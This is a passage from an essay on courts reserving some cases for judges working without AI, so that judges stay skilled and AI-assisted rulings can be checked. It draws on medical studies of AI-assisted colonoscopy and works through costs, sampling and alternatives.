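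Over a year of 220 working days, the reserve means 2,750 fewer rulings, which is a large loss if the only aim is to prepare for outages. In the 15-day outage described earlier, judges who were out of practice and managed five rulings a day instead of six would decide 300 fewer cases. Even if they could decide nothing without AI, the court would lose only the 1,800 rulings that practised judges would have issued. Some of those cases might be urgent, and a court that stopped trusting its software might have to manage without it for much longer than 15 days. But the reserve has to be justified mainly by its benefits in ordinary times, when it keeps judges able to check AI drafts and shows whether AI-assisted rulings are any good.

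A court could use human-only rulings reasonably well to test whether AI assistance changes how often judges err. Suppose 10% of human-only rulings and 6% of AI-assisted ones are wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the court would need experienced judges to redecide about 720 files of each kind without knowing which had been decided with AI. This assumes the experienced judges never err. The court would collect enough human-only rulings in two months, but redeciding all 1,440 files at six a day would take 240 working days, or more than a year of one judge's time.

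The Polish study shows how this comparison can mislead. Before AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the months afterward, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. AI seems to help if only the two later figures are compared, but both are lower than the first. Budzyń and colleagues point out that people who normally use AI may do worse without it than people did before they had it, which can make the tool look good by comparison. A court should therefore also grade a sample of rulings from before it adopted AI, while allowing for changes in the law and in the cases people bring.

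### Which cases, and whose

A court could reserve its most serious cases for judges working without AI, such as those that may end in prison or in taking a child into care, where the arguments for a human judge are strongest. But the judges who hear deposit disputes would get no practice, and the court would learn nothing about how well AI works on them. Reserving the easiest cases would burden the court less and give new judges somewhere to start, but experienced judges would practise only the skills they are least likely to forget.

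A random draw within each type of case avoids both problems. Judges would practise on the same mix of disputes they normally decide, and the two groups of rulings would be comparable. The court should make the draw after a case is filed, so lawyers can't time their filings to get the treatment they prefer.

Courts already assign many cases to judges at random, and a strict judge and a lenient one can differ more than the same judge with and without AI. A tenant might still reasonably ask why a lottery should decide whether a judge reads her exhibits without AI. But while nobody knows which kind of ruling is more accurate, neither the litigants assigned human-only rulings nor those assigned AI-assisted ones have an obvious complaint. The lottery must not send anyone to a slower queue, because the human-only group would then wait longer to provide information that benefits everyone else.

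Once the court has results, random selection becomes harder to defend. If human-only rulings are wrong 10% of the time and AI-assisted ones 6%, the reserve adds about three wrong rulings every four days. The court could justify that only by the value of keeping its judges in practice, and should probably shrink the reserve or move the practice elsewhere. If the rates are reversed, AI assistance adds nearly seven wrong rulings a day among the 169 people outside the reserve. Without some human-only cases, the court might never discover that its AI-assisted rulings were worse.

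Letting parties leave the reserve could spoil the comparison, though it would seem kinder. If landlords with weak cases tended to ask for AI, the remaining human-only cases would differ from the rest. The court could still compare the groups as originally drawn, whichever procedure each party ended up with, but differences would be harder to detect. For the most serious cases, it could skip the lottery and give everyone the human-only procedure.

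### Other ways to stay in practice

A simpler arrangement, suggested by the example of the Polish clinics, is for the whole court to work without AI on certain days. If a court did this on one working day in ten, each judge would issue 96 rulings in ten days instead of 100, a loss of 4%. About one ruling in sixteen would be human-only, compared with one in ten under the reserve. These days would also test whether clerks could find the paper forms and whether the files were available offline. If the court chose the days in advance and didn't move urgent or difficult cases away from them, it could also use the rulings from those days as a baseline.

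Drills on old files put no litigant at risk. The court can plant a missed precedent in them and see which judges find it, which it can't do with a live case. But a day of drills produces no rulings, so spending one day in ten on them would cut output by 10%. Courts would probably do better to use drills a few times a year for testing and leave routine practice to real cases. A judge who forms her own view before she opens an AI draft also gets practice on every case, but the AI saves her much less time.

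The court could delay AI for people still learning, instead of rationing it. In the same exchange of letters on the Polish study, two doctors in Israel propose regular sessions without AI for trainees, along with structured competence tests. New judges and clerks could similarly spend their first months without AI. The Norwegian trial gives some reason not to extend that period for years, because its less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI and were no worse afterwards. But all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it does not show what happens to people who learn with AI from the first day.

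A court could also keep a few judges who never use AI. Three judges could decide a tenth of the 200-case court's work, and their rulings would be a baseline unaffected by AI. But in an outage only those three would be practised at deciding without AI, and any difference between their rulings and everyone else's might come from the judges themselves rather than from AI. A rule modelled on the six-month limit for pilots would keep more judges practised. A judge who had not decided a case without AI in the past six months would have to do so before the court counted her as part of its fallback.

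### Skills a court could let go

Some skills can be lost without harm. Van de Sande and colleagues distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation, in which people practise part of a task less because a tool reliably does it, and give more attention to the rest. For example, a doctor who uses AI to detect polyps may spend more time checking that the camera has covered the whole bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this to the use of calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong.

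Judges once found precedents through printed indexes. Now that electronic databases do this, few judges would be quick at using the printed indexes, but hardly anyone wants to reserve a tenth of cases for them to keep the skill. Perhaps people will one day feel the same about summarising a file or drafting the background section of a ruling.

The comparison with legal databases works for finding a case but less well for understanding it. A judge who finds a precedent in a database still reads it and decides what it means, whereas one who relies on an AI summary may do neither. A calculator is also a poor comparison, because AI is sometimes wrong in ways its user can detect only by doing the work. Van de Sande and colleagues accept this in medicine, and want hospitals to schedule practice with the AI off and to audit doctors' performance with and without it separately.

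A court could decide which skills its judges must keep by asking what a judge would need to notice a wrong answer from the software and to work on a day without it. She could probably forget how to format an order, since a clerk can do that, and how to build a timeline quickly, since she could still build one slowly. She would have to remember how to read a statute, question a witness and tell what an earlier case decided.
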